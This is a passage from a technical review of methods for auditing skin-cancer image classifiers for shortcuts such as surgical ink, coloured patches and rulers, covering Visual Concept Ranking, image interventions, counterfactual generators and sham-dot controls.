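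The test is more lenient than its strict-looking threshold suggests. The spread of the bootstrap replicates already estimates the score's uncertainty, but a t-test divides that spread by the square root of the number of replicates, as if each replicate used new photographs. With 25 replicates, a word passes the corrected threshold if its average lies about 1.2 standard deviations from zero, whereas it would need to lie about 4.6 away if the spread itself served as the standard error. The test is best read as a check that the sign of the score is stable on these photographs.

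A word can have a stable sign without being meaningful. Kim and colleagues warned that even a random set of pictures produces a vector, and they typically retrained each vector 500 times against new random pictures to exclude vectors with inconsistent results. Resampling gives less protection in VCR because the image-text model assigns every word a fixed score for every photograph, so even an irrelevant word can have a perfectly stable vector. When Janizek and colleagues applied VCR to photographs of fish and golf balls, the top fish words included "carp" and "freshwater", but also "syndicate", "marrow" and "sphere".

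### A benchmark with known effects

To find out whether the scores track a model's behaviour, Janizek and colleagues needed models whose dependence on each feature they could measure. They drew simple pictures with eight pairs of features:

- red and green rectangles
- horizontal and vertical bars
- squares and circles
- one shape and many
- empty and filled shapes
- striped and solid shapes
- shapes on the left and on the right
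- shapes at the top and at the bottom

They then fine-tuned OpenFlamingo on 400 of these pictures at a time to complete "This image is" with "positive" or "negative". Across the training sets, the correlation between a feature and the label varied in five steps from −1 to +1, and the other feature of the pair always had the opposite correlation. These values are approximate, since by the formula in the paper's appendix, a feature with a correlation of "zero" appears in half of the positive pictures and a quarter of the negative ones. With ten replicates of each condition and two features per pair, there were 800 cases for comparing a VCR score with an effect.

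They measured the effect on 200 new pictures, 50 for each combination of the two features being present or absent. Because the set is balanced, the difference in the average probability of "positive" between pictures with and without a feature estimates that feature's interventional effect.

Across the 800 cases, the VCR scores and the measured effects had a correlation of 0.53, so a linear fit to the scores explains about 28% of the variation in the effects. The ranking is therefore useful for choosing what to test, but the correlation is far too weak for an auditor to skip the test. VCR failed on both position pairs. Any of its steps could be at fault, but if the image-text model does not distinguish shapes on the left from shapes on the right, the regression has nothing useful to fit.

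Two details make me-too readings of the 0.53 risky.

An auditor with a different model or word list can't assume the same accuracy. For two of the eight pairs, the researchers' planned words were not significant, so they picked replacements from the top-ranked words. They used "loops" and "spots" for empty and filled shapes, and "bars" and "cube" for striped and solid ones. The new words suit the pictures, but choosing them from the results probably raised the correlation.

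A much simpler baseline also did slightly better when Janizek and colleagues repeated the benchmark with other models and layers. It ignores the inside of the tested model and correlates that model's output with the image-text model's score for a word on each picture. They explain that correlation was a good guide to what the tested model had learned because the training and test pictures were similar, and that the baseline didn't have to fit a vector from a small sample.

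### When the probe images mislead

They then built a case in which correlation gives the wrong direction. They trained each model on images with one reliable feature and one spurious feature, then switched the spurious feature to the opposite class in the probe set.

| Pictures | Feature | Present in positive pictures | Present in negative pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Reliable | 100% | 0% |
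| Training | Spurious | 10% | 90% |
| Probe set | Reliable | 100% | 0% |
| Probe set | Spurious | 80% | 20% |

A model trained this way should treat the spurious feature as a sign of "negative", if it uses the feature at all. In the probe set, however, the feature appears mostly in positive pictures, which the model labels correctly using the reliable feature. The baseline therefore shows the spurious feature and the output rising together.

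The researchers left out the two position pairs and trained ten replicates for each of the other six pairs. VCR gave the spurious feature the expected negative sign in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for the baseline. This is good evidence that VCR does more than repeat the correlations in its probe set, and the best argument for using gradients.

The 92% is not quite a rate of correct answers. The researchers counted a negative score as correct because of how they had built the training set. But the reliable feature was enough to label every training picture, so a model could have ignored the spurious one, as the network of Goyal and colleagues learned to ignore colour. The right score for such a model would be zero, and a negative score would be a false alarm counted as correct.

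The baseline is a simple version of Model Auditing with MONET (MA-MONET), an existing method for skin classifiers. MONET is an image-text model that its developers trained on 105,550 dermatology images with text from papers and textbooks. The auditor uses it to score photographs for medical concepts, then looks for concepts that correlate with the classifier's outputs or errors. The 18% comes from drawn shapes arranged to make correlations misleading, so it doesn't measure how well this approach works on skin.

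Unlike VCR, which needs gradients, MA-MONET needs only a model's outputs, so an auditor could apply it to GPT-4o. Correlation is also the right tool for finding out which kinds of photograph a classifier gets wrong, but it is poorly suited to finding out why, as the ink example in the first section showed.

### What the method flagged on skin

Janizek and colleagues ran VCR on OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of skin tone (light or dark) and prompt (zero-shot, or in-context with labelled examples). In every run except the one with light skin and the in-context prompt, "tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" or both were among the significant concepts that raised the probability of "malignant".

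Purpura and petechiae are spots of bleeding under the skin. The photographs that most strongly activated the purpura and petechiae concept showed blue and purple ink, as did those for "tattoo". The researchers concluded that the model was using ink as a shortcut. An auditor who trusted the label might have reported that the model associates such bleeding with cancer, which sounds like a medical judgement.

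In a second model, OpenFlamingo-4B, the concepts that lowered the probability of "malignant" included "neck", "collar" and "teeth", whose top photographs showed faces and necks. "Hair" also lowered it, but its top photographs showed scalps in particular, and the researchers took the concept to mean the scalp. This affects the experiment because a test of "hair" might add a few hairs to an arm, while a test of "scalp" has to change the whole background.

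An image-text model can be expected to get some labels wrong. MONET's developers tested such models on 21 skin concepts with human labels, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CLIP, a general-purpose model of the same type as OpenCLIP, averaged 0.692, and MONET averaged 0.766. A word can still be useful if its score consistently tracks something visible, as "tattoo" seems to track ink, but a person has to work out what the visible thing is.

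Looking at the top photographs is a sensible way to check what a vector tracks, and Kim and colleagues did the same with TCAV. They took pictures of stripes that they had not used to fit their vector for "CEO" and sorted them by that vector, and pinstripes came first. In a supplementary analysis of chest X-rays, Janizek and colleagues instead chose the pictures by the image-text model's scores. Pictures chosen that way show what the image-text model associates with a word, but they show what the vector tracks in the audited model only if the regression fits well.

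Even when the pictures are well chosen, a person still has to decide which shared property matters. Photographs with surgical ink may also share a close viewpoint, a ruler or a lesion that looked alarming enough to mark. Any of these could contribute to the image-text score and therefore to the vector.

The contrast between light and dark skin also needs care. Two nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, so a result that is significant with one prompt but not with the other doesn't show that the scores differ. Showing that examples reduced the model's dependence on ink for light skin would require testing the difference between the scores directly.

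If the contrast is real, it might help explain the original puzzle. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the example photographs may have contained different amounts of ink for different skin types. But losing this cue would lower F1 on light skin only if ink were more common on the malignant lesions in DDI than on the benign ones. That is not obvious, since doctors had biopsied every lesion in the set and so had reason to mark the benign ones too.

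### Whether the score is causal

Janizek and colleagues claim that VCR can distinguish features that influence a model's predictions from features that merely correlate with them. The gradient supports part of this claim, because it comes from the model itself and correctly describes how the output would respond to a very small change in the activations. But the concept vector may not point in the direction the activations would move if someone added the feature to a photograph.

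*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that a concept vector made from regression weights often doesn't point in the direction in which activations change with the concept. The paper separates an activation into a signal, which changes with the concept, and a distractor, which varies for other reasons. Fitting a regression to predict the concept from the activations produces weights that cancel the distractor, and this can turn the vector away from the signal. Visual Concept Ranking uses regression weights of this kind.

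The error can even reverse the sign of a feature's estimated effect. Suppose a layer has two activations. Adding ink raises the first by 1 and doesn't change the second, while brighter lighting raises both by the same amount. The regression has to subtract the second activation from the first to predict ink regardless of lighting, so its weights, which form the concept vector, are (1, −1). If the malignancy score equals the first activation plus twice the second, adding ink raises the score by 1. But the derivative along the concept vector is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, so VCR would list ink among the features that lower the score.

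The paper's remedy, a "pattern" vector, estimates how the activations change with the concept instead of predicting the concept from them. In this example it would recover the right direction, (1, 0), as long as ink and lighting are unrelated in the probe set. If photographs with ink tend to be brighter, the pattern vector includes part of the effect of brightness. The paper also reports that regression vectors are sensitive to the strength of the penalty and to the random seed when data are scarce, and an audit with a few hundred photographs may well have this problem.

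Correlated features also cause trouble if the layer has discarded the information needed to separate them. The invented archive from the first section had ink on 45 of 50 malignant lesions and 5 of 50 benign ones, and classifier A ignored the ink. Suppose the last layer of A holds a single number, its estimate for the lesion, which is 0.90 or 0.10. Ink is more common when this number is higher, and a regression that predicts ink from it has a slope of 1. Raising the number also raises the malignancy score, so the derivative is positive and VCR flags ink, even though adding ink to the photographs would not change A's predictions.

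Layers in real networks encode more than the final prediction, and the shifted benchmark shows that VCR can often separate two features that occur together. However, the researchers fine-tuned only one block of the network for that benchmark, so much general information about the pictures probably remained. The last layer is also a questionable place to look for causes, because only a rescaling and the calculation of the word probabilities come after it. A derivative taken there leaves out nearly all the processing that turns an ink mark into a score.

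Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON Decomposition* that methods that test one concept at a time flag concepts that merely correlate with the outcome or with each other. Unlike the methods they describe, VCR also tests whether the output responds to the concept, but it still fits each word's vector separately. It can therefore flag the same feature under two names, as it did with "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", which turned out to be the same ink.

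The derivative also describes only the effect of very small changes in the activations. Drawing an ink mark changes them a lot, and the output may level off or reverse along the way. Moving along a concept vector may even produce activations that no photograph could cause. VCR also uses only the log-probability of "malignant", which can rise without favouring that diagnosis over "benign".

The flagged features may still be right. Janizek and colleagues describe VCR as a way to generate hypotheses that people must interpret and check. *Representation Is Not Reliance* takes a similar approach with other vision models, using automated concept discovery to find candidate shortcuts and causal diagnostics to examine them.

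The ink hypothesis predicts that purple marks on plain skin will raise the log-probability of "malignant" on dark skin with either prompt, but on light skin only with the zero-shot prompt. For OpenFlamingo-4B, a face or scalp in the background should lower that log-probability. Testing these predictions means changing the pixels and running the whole model again, so the result does not depend on the word list, the regression or the choice of layer. The test also gives the size of the effect of a precisely described mark, which a derivative along a fitted direction cannot give.

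## Other ways to change one feature in a skin image

Drawing purple dots on generated skin changes nothing else in the image, so the result is easy to interpret, but the image is unlike any photograph a clinic would take. Other researchers have worked with real lesions. They have inked patients' skin, pasted objects into photographs or erased objects from them, and used generative models to add artefacts or to search for changes that alter a classifier's prediction.

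An auditor choosing between these methods has to consider how closely the edited image resembles the photographs the classifier is used on, whether the edit changes only the named feature, and which features the method can change. These aims conflict. For example, marking the skin with a surgeon's pen gives completely realistic ink, but it can't make a mole more symmetrical.

### Inking the patient

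Winkler and colleagues took dermoscopic images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without gentian violet, a dye surgeons use to mark skin, so each lesion served as its own comparison. They made a third set by cropping out the dye by hand. They tested the commercial classifier mentioned in the first section, a convolutional network trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Moles correctly called benign (of 107) | AUC |
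|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 (95.7%) | 90 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 (100%) | 49 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 (100%) | 104 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

With ink on the skin, the classifier wrongly flagged 41 more of the 107 moles. It also detected one more melanoma, but only because the ink raised scores in general.

The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen mole. It fell by only 0.047 even though specificity collapsed. This is possible because specificity depends on a fixed threshold and the AUC does not. If ink added the same amount to every score, many moles would cross the threshold, but the lesions would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change. An auditor who checked only the AUC would have missed most of the effect that the drop in specificity revealed.

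This design is good at isolating the ink's effect because the patient, body site and lesion are the same in both photographs. But the photographs can still differ in lighting, angle or the pressure of the dermatoscope, which editing a single file avoids.

Some of the ink may also not have been real. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), which used test images from the Heidelberg group, reports that some lesions were photographed again after the skin was inked, while for others the marks were superimposed electronically. If that is true of the images behind the 2019 figures, the 45.8% combines two different interventions.

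Cropping is a much less precise edit because, besides removing the ink, it cuts away surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the frame. The classifier got 90 moles right without ink and 104 after cropping, so one or both of these other changes must have helped with the additional 14. The fall from 90 to 49 with ink is therefore a better estimate of the ink's effect than the rise from 49 to 104 with cropping, which overstates it.

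Even a test with real ink does not show which property of the mark matters. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) examined which images a network treated as similar. A network trained on ordinary images responded to oval outlines, which could come from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. It did not seem to group images by whether they contained ink or dark corners. If the commercial classifier works in the same way, a ring of ink around a mole might raise the score because of its shape, and green ink would raise it as much as violet. To test this, a doctor would have to mark the same patient several times in different colours and shapes.

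Winkler and colleagues computed heat maps with the plain gradient method, and these also highlighted the ink. The maps alone would have been weak evidence, because gradient maps in the planted-tag experiments described earlier highlighted a tag almost as readily when the network ignored it as when it used it. They are believable here because the intervention also showed that the ink affected the network's predictions.

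Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images. This is a plausible cause, but the experiment does not test it because it measures only how the trained classifier behaves.

The main drawback of physically changing the feature, as in inking patients, is that it can test only changes a doctor can make during an appointment, such as adding ink, laying down a ruler, shaving off hair or changing the lamp. A doctor can't alter the lesion's border or the patient's age. The method is also slow, and melanomas are scarce. With only 23 melanomas, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity without ink was wide, from 79% to 99.2%.

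### Erasing and pasting coloured patches

Editing existing photographs avoids the shortage of patients. It also helps determine whether classifiers respond to the coloured patches in photographs of children's moles or to the children's skin, which the statistical tests of Reimers and colleagues left unresolved.

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied patches in images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC)'s large public archive. Patches appeared in 8,973 of their 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. They classified an image as malignant if the predicted probability of malignancy was above 0.4.

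Earlier researchers had covered parts of an image with black or grey boxes and observed the classifier's output. But the training images probably contained no such boxes, so the classifier's score may change just because the image is unusual. Nauta and colleagues instead used inpainting, which replaced the patches with plausible skin.

Nauta and colleagues first needed a mask showing which pixels belonged to the patch. Rieger and colleagues had already made such masks by dividing each image into small regions and selecting those whose colour was far from that of average skin. Some masks missed the patch's edge, leaving a rim of blue that may cause an inpainting model to fill the hole with more blue. Nauta and colleagues therefore widened every mask by a few pixels. They took an inpainting model trained on photographs of celebrities' faces and retrained it on lesion images without patches,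 using random oval holes near the edges, so that it would produce only skin.

For the opposite edit, they cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded by hand any image where a patch landed on the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images.

They also trained a second classifier in the same way after erasing the patches from the training images.

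| Test images | Correct, original classifier | Correct, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same images, patch erased | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, without patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same images, patch pasted in | 19.1% | 51.2% |

We can partly answer the question about the children from the first two rows. The original classifier was right on 53.7% of benign images that had never had a patch, 46 percentage points lower than on those with one. Erasing the patches reduced its accuracy by 21 points, so the patches account for a little under half of the gap. The other 25 points must come from some other difference between the two groups of images. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may appear beside lesions that are easier to recognise as benign. Young skin could also contribute.

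Pasting a patch beside a malignant lesion had a larger effect. Of the 361 malignant lesions, the original classifier identified about 320 correctly without the patch and only 69 with it. The paper reports this loss of 251 as 69.5% of the correctly classified lesions, but that is the share of all 361. As a share of the 320, it is 78%.

Removing patches from benign images changed the average probability by 0.27, and inserting them into malignant images changed it by 0.46. Insertion is not necessarily the stronger intervention, though, because the benign images started with probabilities very close to zero and may have moved further on the logit scale.

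A pasted patch also hides the skin beneath it, and losing that skin might have affected the prediction. To check, Nauta and colleagues inpainted the same area instead of covering it with a patch. Inpainting did not cause the large drops seen with the patches, so the patches themselves must have caused them.

Pasting in a patch cut the retrained classifier's sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2% (last result in the table). Provided the masks had caught every patch, this classifier had seen none during training, so it could not have learned that patches go with benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues think the patches may be so unlike its training data that its output becomes unreliable.

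This makes the effect of any pasted object, including dots, harder to interpret. Pasting a patch does change the classifier's score, but this does not prove that the classifier learned a shortcut from its training data, because an unfamiliar object can also change the score. From the published figures, the average change in the malignancy probability was about −0.46 for the original classifier and −0.20 for the retrained one. If the two classifiers are otherwise alike, roughly two-fifths of the original effect would have occurred without any learned link between patches and benign lesions.

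These averages keep the sign of each change, whereas Nauta and colleagues mainly report the mean absolute change, which ignores direction and so can suggest an effect even when rises and falls largely cancel out. This makes little difference for the original classifier, because nearly all its scores moved in the same direction. For the retrained classifier, erasing patches from benign images gave a mean absolute change of 0.044. However, the malignancy probability rose in 40% of the images and mostly fell in the others, and the signed average is a fall of only about 0.006.

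### How good the edits were

Inpainting might itself leave traces that a classifier can detect. Nauta and colleagues tested this by inpainting random ovals in test images that had no patches. The mean structural similarity index between the inpainted images and the originals was 0.970, where 1 means identical. This is encouraging, but the index was bound to be fairly high because most pixels in each image had not changed.

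The classifier's response is a more useful check. For most images, the probability barely moved after a random fill. In a few, it fell by 0.2 or more, often because the oval had covered part of the lesion. In a small number of cases, the fill had erased ruler markings. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions in this archive, so Nauta and colleagues may have found a second shortcut while checking the method.

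The repair may also have introduced a weak shortcut. Every inpainted area in the retraining set was in a benign image, so the classifier could have learned to associate inpainting with benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues considered this and found little evidence for it. But random fills lowered the retrained classifier's sensitivity from 86.8% to 79.3%, and the original's only from 90.2% to 87.0%. The larger drop is consistent with such an association. The researchers suggest adding random fills to images of every kind during training, which should prevent it.

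The method works only for features with a clear outline, such as patches and ink marks, and somebody still has to find every ink mark. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, annotated artefacts in ISIC 2019, a widely used collection of dermoscopic images. They used a partly automatic procedure for hair and rulers, but had to review ink and vignetting (darkening towards the edges) manually in image-editing software. An auditor who wants to erase ink from thousands of photographs should expect similar manual work.

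Erasing large artefacts, such as the dark corners that a dermatoscope's round lens can leave in an image, is harder still because the inpainting model has less surrounding skin to work from. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) recounts earlier evidence that dark corners bias classification towards melanoma when they cover much of the image. Auditors will therefore most want to test images with large dark corners, even though these are the hardest to edit cleanly.

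### Rendered artefacts

Pasting an object into an image requires no inpainting, but the object keeps the lighting of its original image. In *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts* (2022), Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl superimposed templates on dermoscopic images to compare three network designs. The templates were bubbles, rulers and ink marks cut by hand from real images, so the artefacts were real but had no physical connection to the skin beneath them.

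*OASIS* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration, deals with the lighting by adding the artefact before the image is rendered. Its program builds a three-dimensional model of a 20-millimetre square of skin, with layers of tissue, blood vessels, hair and a lesion. It then places a ruler or a coloured calibration chart in the scene and calculates how light would reach a camera above it, so the added object and the skin share the same light. To make a dark frame, it places a black ring beneath the camera.

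The program makes the scene with and without the artefact, along with a mask marking the artefact's exact pixels. Each image with its mask takes about two minutes on a graphics card, so making 500 scenes both with and without an artefact would take roughly 33 hours. Sizikova and colleagues made 48,642 images with masks, covering calibration charts, rulers, dark frames, hair and blood vessels, but not ink.

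The program isolates the charts, rulers and frames almost perfectly because each is a separate object in the scene. It isolates blood vessels less well, because making them visible involves both enlarging the vessel network and thinning the dermis, a layer of the skin. If a classifier's predictions differ between the paired images, either change could be the cause.

Sizikova and colleagues used the images to compare inpainting methods and to train programs that edit photographs and programs that trace a lesion's outline. They deliberately left out diagnosis, because diagnosing skin cancer typically requires a biopsy, which a synthetic lesion can't have. Without diagnoses, an auditor can't measure a classifier's sensitivity or specificity, but could still measure an interventional effect by running the classifier on the same synthetic lesion with and without a ruler and comparing the scores.

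The images in such a test differ statistically from patients' photographs, the synthetic lesions do not represent any particular disease, and the lighting is simpler than a dermatoscope's. A classifier may therefore respond differently to a ruler beside an artificial lesion than to a ruler beside a melanoma.

A renderer can change features that no doctor or photo editor can change cleanly. In OASIS, skin tone depends mainly on the fraction of melanosomes, the pigment-carrying bodies in skin cells. In principle, an auditor could change this fraction to darken the skin around a lesion without altering the lesion, lighting or camera. No one has used OASIS for such a test, but the test would address a question that edited photographs have so far left open.

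### Artefacts from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with noise and removing it in small steps, usually guided by a written prompt. Such models can add an artefact to a patient's photograph and match the lighting and texture around it, if they have been trained on images of that artefact. Sizikova and colleagues tried a general image-editing model, InstructPix2Pix, and it could not produce the artefacts. They then trained it on the rendered pairs, with instructions to add, for example, a yellow calibration chart.

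After this training, the model added all five kinds of artefact to ISIC images, and the examples look convincing. It could also remove frames, hair and blood vessels, but was worse at removing rulers and charts. Sizikova and colleagues think this is probably because the rendered rulers and charts still look different from those in patients' images. An auditor could therefore use this model to insert a ruler more reliably than to remove one.

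Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, tested melanoma classifiers by using a diffusion method to insert one kind of artefact at a time. This gave them pairs of images to compare directly. They used three public datasets (ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2) and found that the classifiers were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to the other artefacts.

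This agrees with the earlier results for ink and patches, even though the researchers used different classifiers and quite different editing methods. A side effect of one method, such as the sharp edge of a pasted patch, is therefore unlikely to explain all the results. The ranking of artefacts is harder to interpret, because a ruler across the whole image is a bigger change than a thin hair, and a classifier may be more sensitive to the ruler for that reason alone.

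Jin and Ghassemi also tried simpler edits. They used boxes to separate the lesion from the background, and classifiers trained on whole images did better than those trained on only one of the two parts. This result is compatible with Winkler and colleagues' finding that their classifier did better after cropping, because they cropped only the test images, and their classifier had been trained on images that might have contained ink. Jin and Ghassemi changed the training images, and a classifier trained without the surrounding skin can't use it to judge how dark a lesion is.

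Their other simple edit was a filter that separates broad areas of colour and shade from fine detail. The broad areas proved essential for predicting melanoma. But such filters isolate features poorly. One that removes a ruler's fine lines will also blur a mole's pigment network, which dermatologists use for diagnosis.

A diffusion model that regenerates the whole image to add a ruler may also slightly change the lesion, and a person comparing the two pictures might not notice. If there is a mask for the ruler, an auditor can copy the original pixels back everywhere outside it.

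### Letting a generative model find the change

The methods above require the auditor to name the feature in advance. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) instead trained generative models to find changes that affect the prediction, then asked dermatologists to describe them. Their colleagues included Janizek and Daneshjou, who later worked on Visual Concept Ranking. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* describes the study, which appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

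They audited five classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
- the 2018 version of ModelDerm, a later version of which has European approval
- Scanoma, a smartphone app
- Smart Skin Cancer Detection, another smartphone app
- a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition, which they call SIIM-ISIC

For each classifier, they trained one generator on dermoscopic images from ISIC and another on clinical photographs from the Fitzpatrick17k collection. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

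A generator receives a photograph and a target score, such as 0.95, and has to produce an altered version that the classifier will score at about 0.95. Its training minimises a sum of three penalties:

loss = realism penalty + score penalty + 3 × reconstruction penalty

The score penalty grows as the classifier's output moves away from the target. The realism penalty comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. For the reconstruction penalty, the generator has to turn the altered image back into the original. The weight on this penalty controls how much the image may change. The method's developers had suggested a weight of 100, and DeGrave and colleagues lowered it to 3 so that people could see the changes.

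The original method could seriously mislead an auditor because its discriminator compared each generated image with real images that had the target score. This encouraged the generator to copy anything common among high-scoring photographs, whether or not it affected the score. Classifier A in the first section ignored ink, but inked photographs still had high scores because most of them showed cancers. A generator trained this way for A could learn to add ink when the target score was high, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that A uses ink.

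DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator so that it compares generated images with real images of any score. Adding ink then doesn't help the generator, because a photograph without ink looks just as real. Added ink also makes the original image harder to reconstruct. The generator should therefore change only what alters the classifier's output.

This is a strong incentive but not a guarantee. If nearly every dark lesion in the archive had ink beside it, the discriminator would rate a dark lesion without ink as less realistic. A generator that darkened a lesion to raise the classifier's score might therefore add ink as well. How often this happens presumably depends on how strongly the features are correlated in the training images.

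The generators made a benign version and a malignant version of each photograph. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other, not with the original. If a generator blurs everything it produces, both versions will be blurred, so the dermatologists won't mistake the blur for a feature the classifier uses.

DeGrave and colleagues kept a photograph only if each of the five classifiers gave its two versions opposite diagnoses and two dermatologists saw no obvious artefacts. The study used 100 ISIC images and 92 clinical photographs. Two board-certified dermatologists then examined the pairs without knowing which version was which or which classifier was involved. They said which image looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 pairs would have taken each dermatologist around 24 hours.

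### What the counterfactual pairs showed

The difference the dermatologists noted most often was the darkness of the lesion, which they noted in most pairs for all five classifiers and both kinds of image. The classifiers generally scored darker lesions as more malignant, as a dermatologist would. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had never seen in training. Malignant versions also tended to have more colours. In dermoscopic images, three of the classifiers responded to atypical pigment networks, another recognised sign of melanoma.

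The versions also differed in the skin around the lesion. For Scanoma and ModelDerm, the benign versions had more prominent skin grooves. Grooves may indicate age, sun exposure or the part of the body, so using them isn't necessarily a mistake, but DeGrave and colleagues found no literature showing that dermatologists commonly use them as a sign. In dermoscopic images, the benign versions usually had more hair, although in clinical photographs the malignant versions sometimes did. Daneshjou, quoted by Stanford HAI, called one classifier's link between hairiness and melanoma an incorrect association that developers could fix.

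Pinker skin shifted some classifiers' predictions towards benign and others' towards malignant. The pink often covered the whole image evenly, which suggested that it came from the lighting or the camera rather than the patient. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep*, a University of Washington account of the study, DeGrave calls such influences spurious and says they are unwelcome in a clinic.

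The colour finding was also the only one the researchers could check with a direct intervention. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 ISIC images by a fixed amount, changed nothing else and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker made DeepDerm's scores more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the counterfactual pairs had suggested.

The check also shows that a feature that changes in more pairs does not necessarily have a larger effect. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in up to 42% of pairs in one direction, but the colour shift had the largest effect on DeepDerm, lowering its score by 0.17. A generator may change a feature often because it is easy to change or appears in many photographs.

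DeGrave and colleagues could not run the same check for most of their other findings, because no existing method could reliably add or remove a feature such as an atypical pigment network without altering others. The main limitation of all these methods is that the features that matter most to a dermatologist, which are inside the lesion, are the hardest to change one at a time. Diffusion models that take a named concept as an instruction are one attempt to address this limitation.

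Darker background skin is a feature the generators couldn't isolate. In clinical photographs, it was the second most common difference and consistently appeared in the malignant versions. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The cause could be skin tone, in which case the classifier may give more false alarms to patients with dark skin, or lighting, which better photographs may fix. The generators changed both in ways that look alike, so comparing the pairs can't reveal which one is the cause.

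Counterfactual pairs can also miss a shortcut. A generator rarely produces features that are rare in its training photographs, and DeGrave and colleagues give patches as an example. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the five classifiers would fail when a coloured patch appears beside the lesion, although pasting one into the images would test this directly.

### Choosing a method

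The best method depends on the claim being tested. To test how a classifier will behave when surgeons mark moles, few methods are better than using real ink on real patients. If the question is only whether purple marks can change the score, dots on plain skin are enough, and they avoid any interaction with a lesion. When auditors don't yet suspect a particular feature, counterfactual pairs can suggest one to test with a more precise edit, as DeGrave and colleagues did for colour.

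| Method | Realism | Isolation of the feature | Features within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink on the patient (Winkler and colleagues) | Very high | Good, apart from differences between two photographs | Things a doctor can add or change at an appointment |
| Inpainting over an object (Nauta and colleagues) | High when the fill is plain skin | Good if the mask covers the object and misses the lesion | Objects with a clear outline |
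| Pasting an object in (Nauta and colleagues) | Moderate, since the lighting may not match | Good if the object misses the lesion | Objects that someone can cut out of another image |
| Rendering a scene twice (Sizikova and colleagues) | Moderate, with simplified skin and lesions | Very good for separate objects, worse for blood vessels | Charts, rulers, frames and hair; in principle, skin tone |
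| Inserting an artefact by diffusion (Jin and Ghassemi) | Potentially high | Uncertain unless someone checks the rest of the image | Artefacts the model has learned, including ink |
| Counterfactual pairs (DeGrave and colleagues) | High after screening | Poor, because several features can change together | Common features of lesions, skin and lighting, but not rare objects |
| Shifting the colour of the whole image (DeGrave and colleagues) | High for small shifts | Very good | Colour balance |
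| Dots drawn on generated skin (Janizek and colleagues) | Low, since there is no lesion | Very good | Simple marks of any colour, shape or number |

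## Controls and statistics for an image intervention

Janizek and colleagues tested the ink hypothesis on OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct by drawing four dots in one shade of purple at random places on generated skin. As they predicted, the dots raised the log-probability of "malignant" on dark skin with both prompts, but on light skin only with the zero-shot prompt. If nothing else in the pictures changed, the dots caused the rise. It is less clear which property of the dots caused it, or whether the effect really differs between the two skin types.

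### Sham dots

A purple dot is also dark, round and the only object on the skin, and any of these properties might raise the score. The lack of a lesion is a particular worry because the prompt has the model complete "this lesion is". Any added dark spot gives that phrase something to refer to, and a model could reasonably score a spot higher than bare skin.

A sham perturbation deals with this much as a placebo does in a drug trial. It matches the tested edit in size, number and contrast but lacks the flagged feature. Here, the auditor would draw dots of another colour at the same places on the same skin, then calculate

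colour effect = score with purple dots − score with sham dots

Suppose purple dots raise the log-odds of "malignant" by 0.50 and green dots raise them by 0.35. Then only 0.15 of the rise is due to the purple colour. An auditor who compared purple dots only with bare skin would attribute the full 0.50 to purple ink.

Dark green is a better sham colour than brown, red or blue. Brown dots look like moles and red dots look like bleeding, so either could raise the classifier's score for medical reasons, and surgeons also use blue ink. Faded tattoos can look greenish, though, so it makes sense to use a second sham colour as well.

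The sham dots should also be as dark as the purple ones. Relative luminance measures how bright a colour looks to people, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The purple that Janizek and colleagues used has red, green and blue values of 60, 34 and 112 out of 255, which gives a luminance of about 0.033. A green with values of 0, 60 and 0 has a luminance of about 0.032, so its contrast with any skin tone is almost the same as the purple's. A network may weigh the three colours differently than the human eye does, which is another reason to try more than one sham.

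Green discs can't show whether purple discs raise the score because they resemble ink or because they resemble bleeding. Visual Concept Ranking labelled one of its concepts "purpura/petechiae", and a dark purple disc on bare skin arguably looks more like a bruise than a pen stroke. An auditor could test this by drawing purple lines and rings that cover the same area as the discs. If these raise the score as much as the discs do, bleeding becomes a less likely explanation. Drawing the marks beside an existing lesion would also help, because the image would then contain a lesion for the prompt to refer to.

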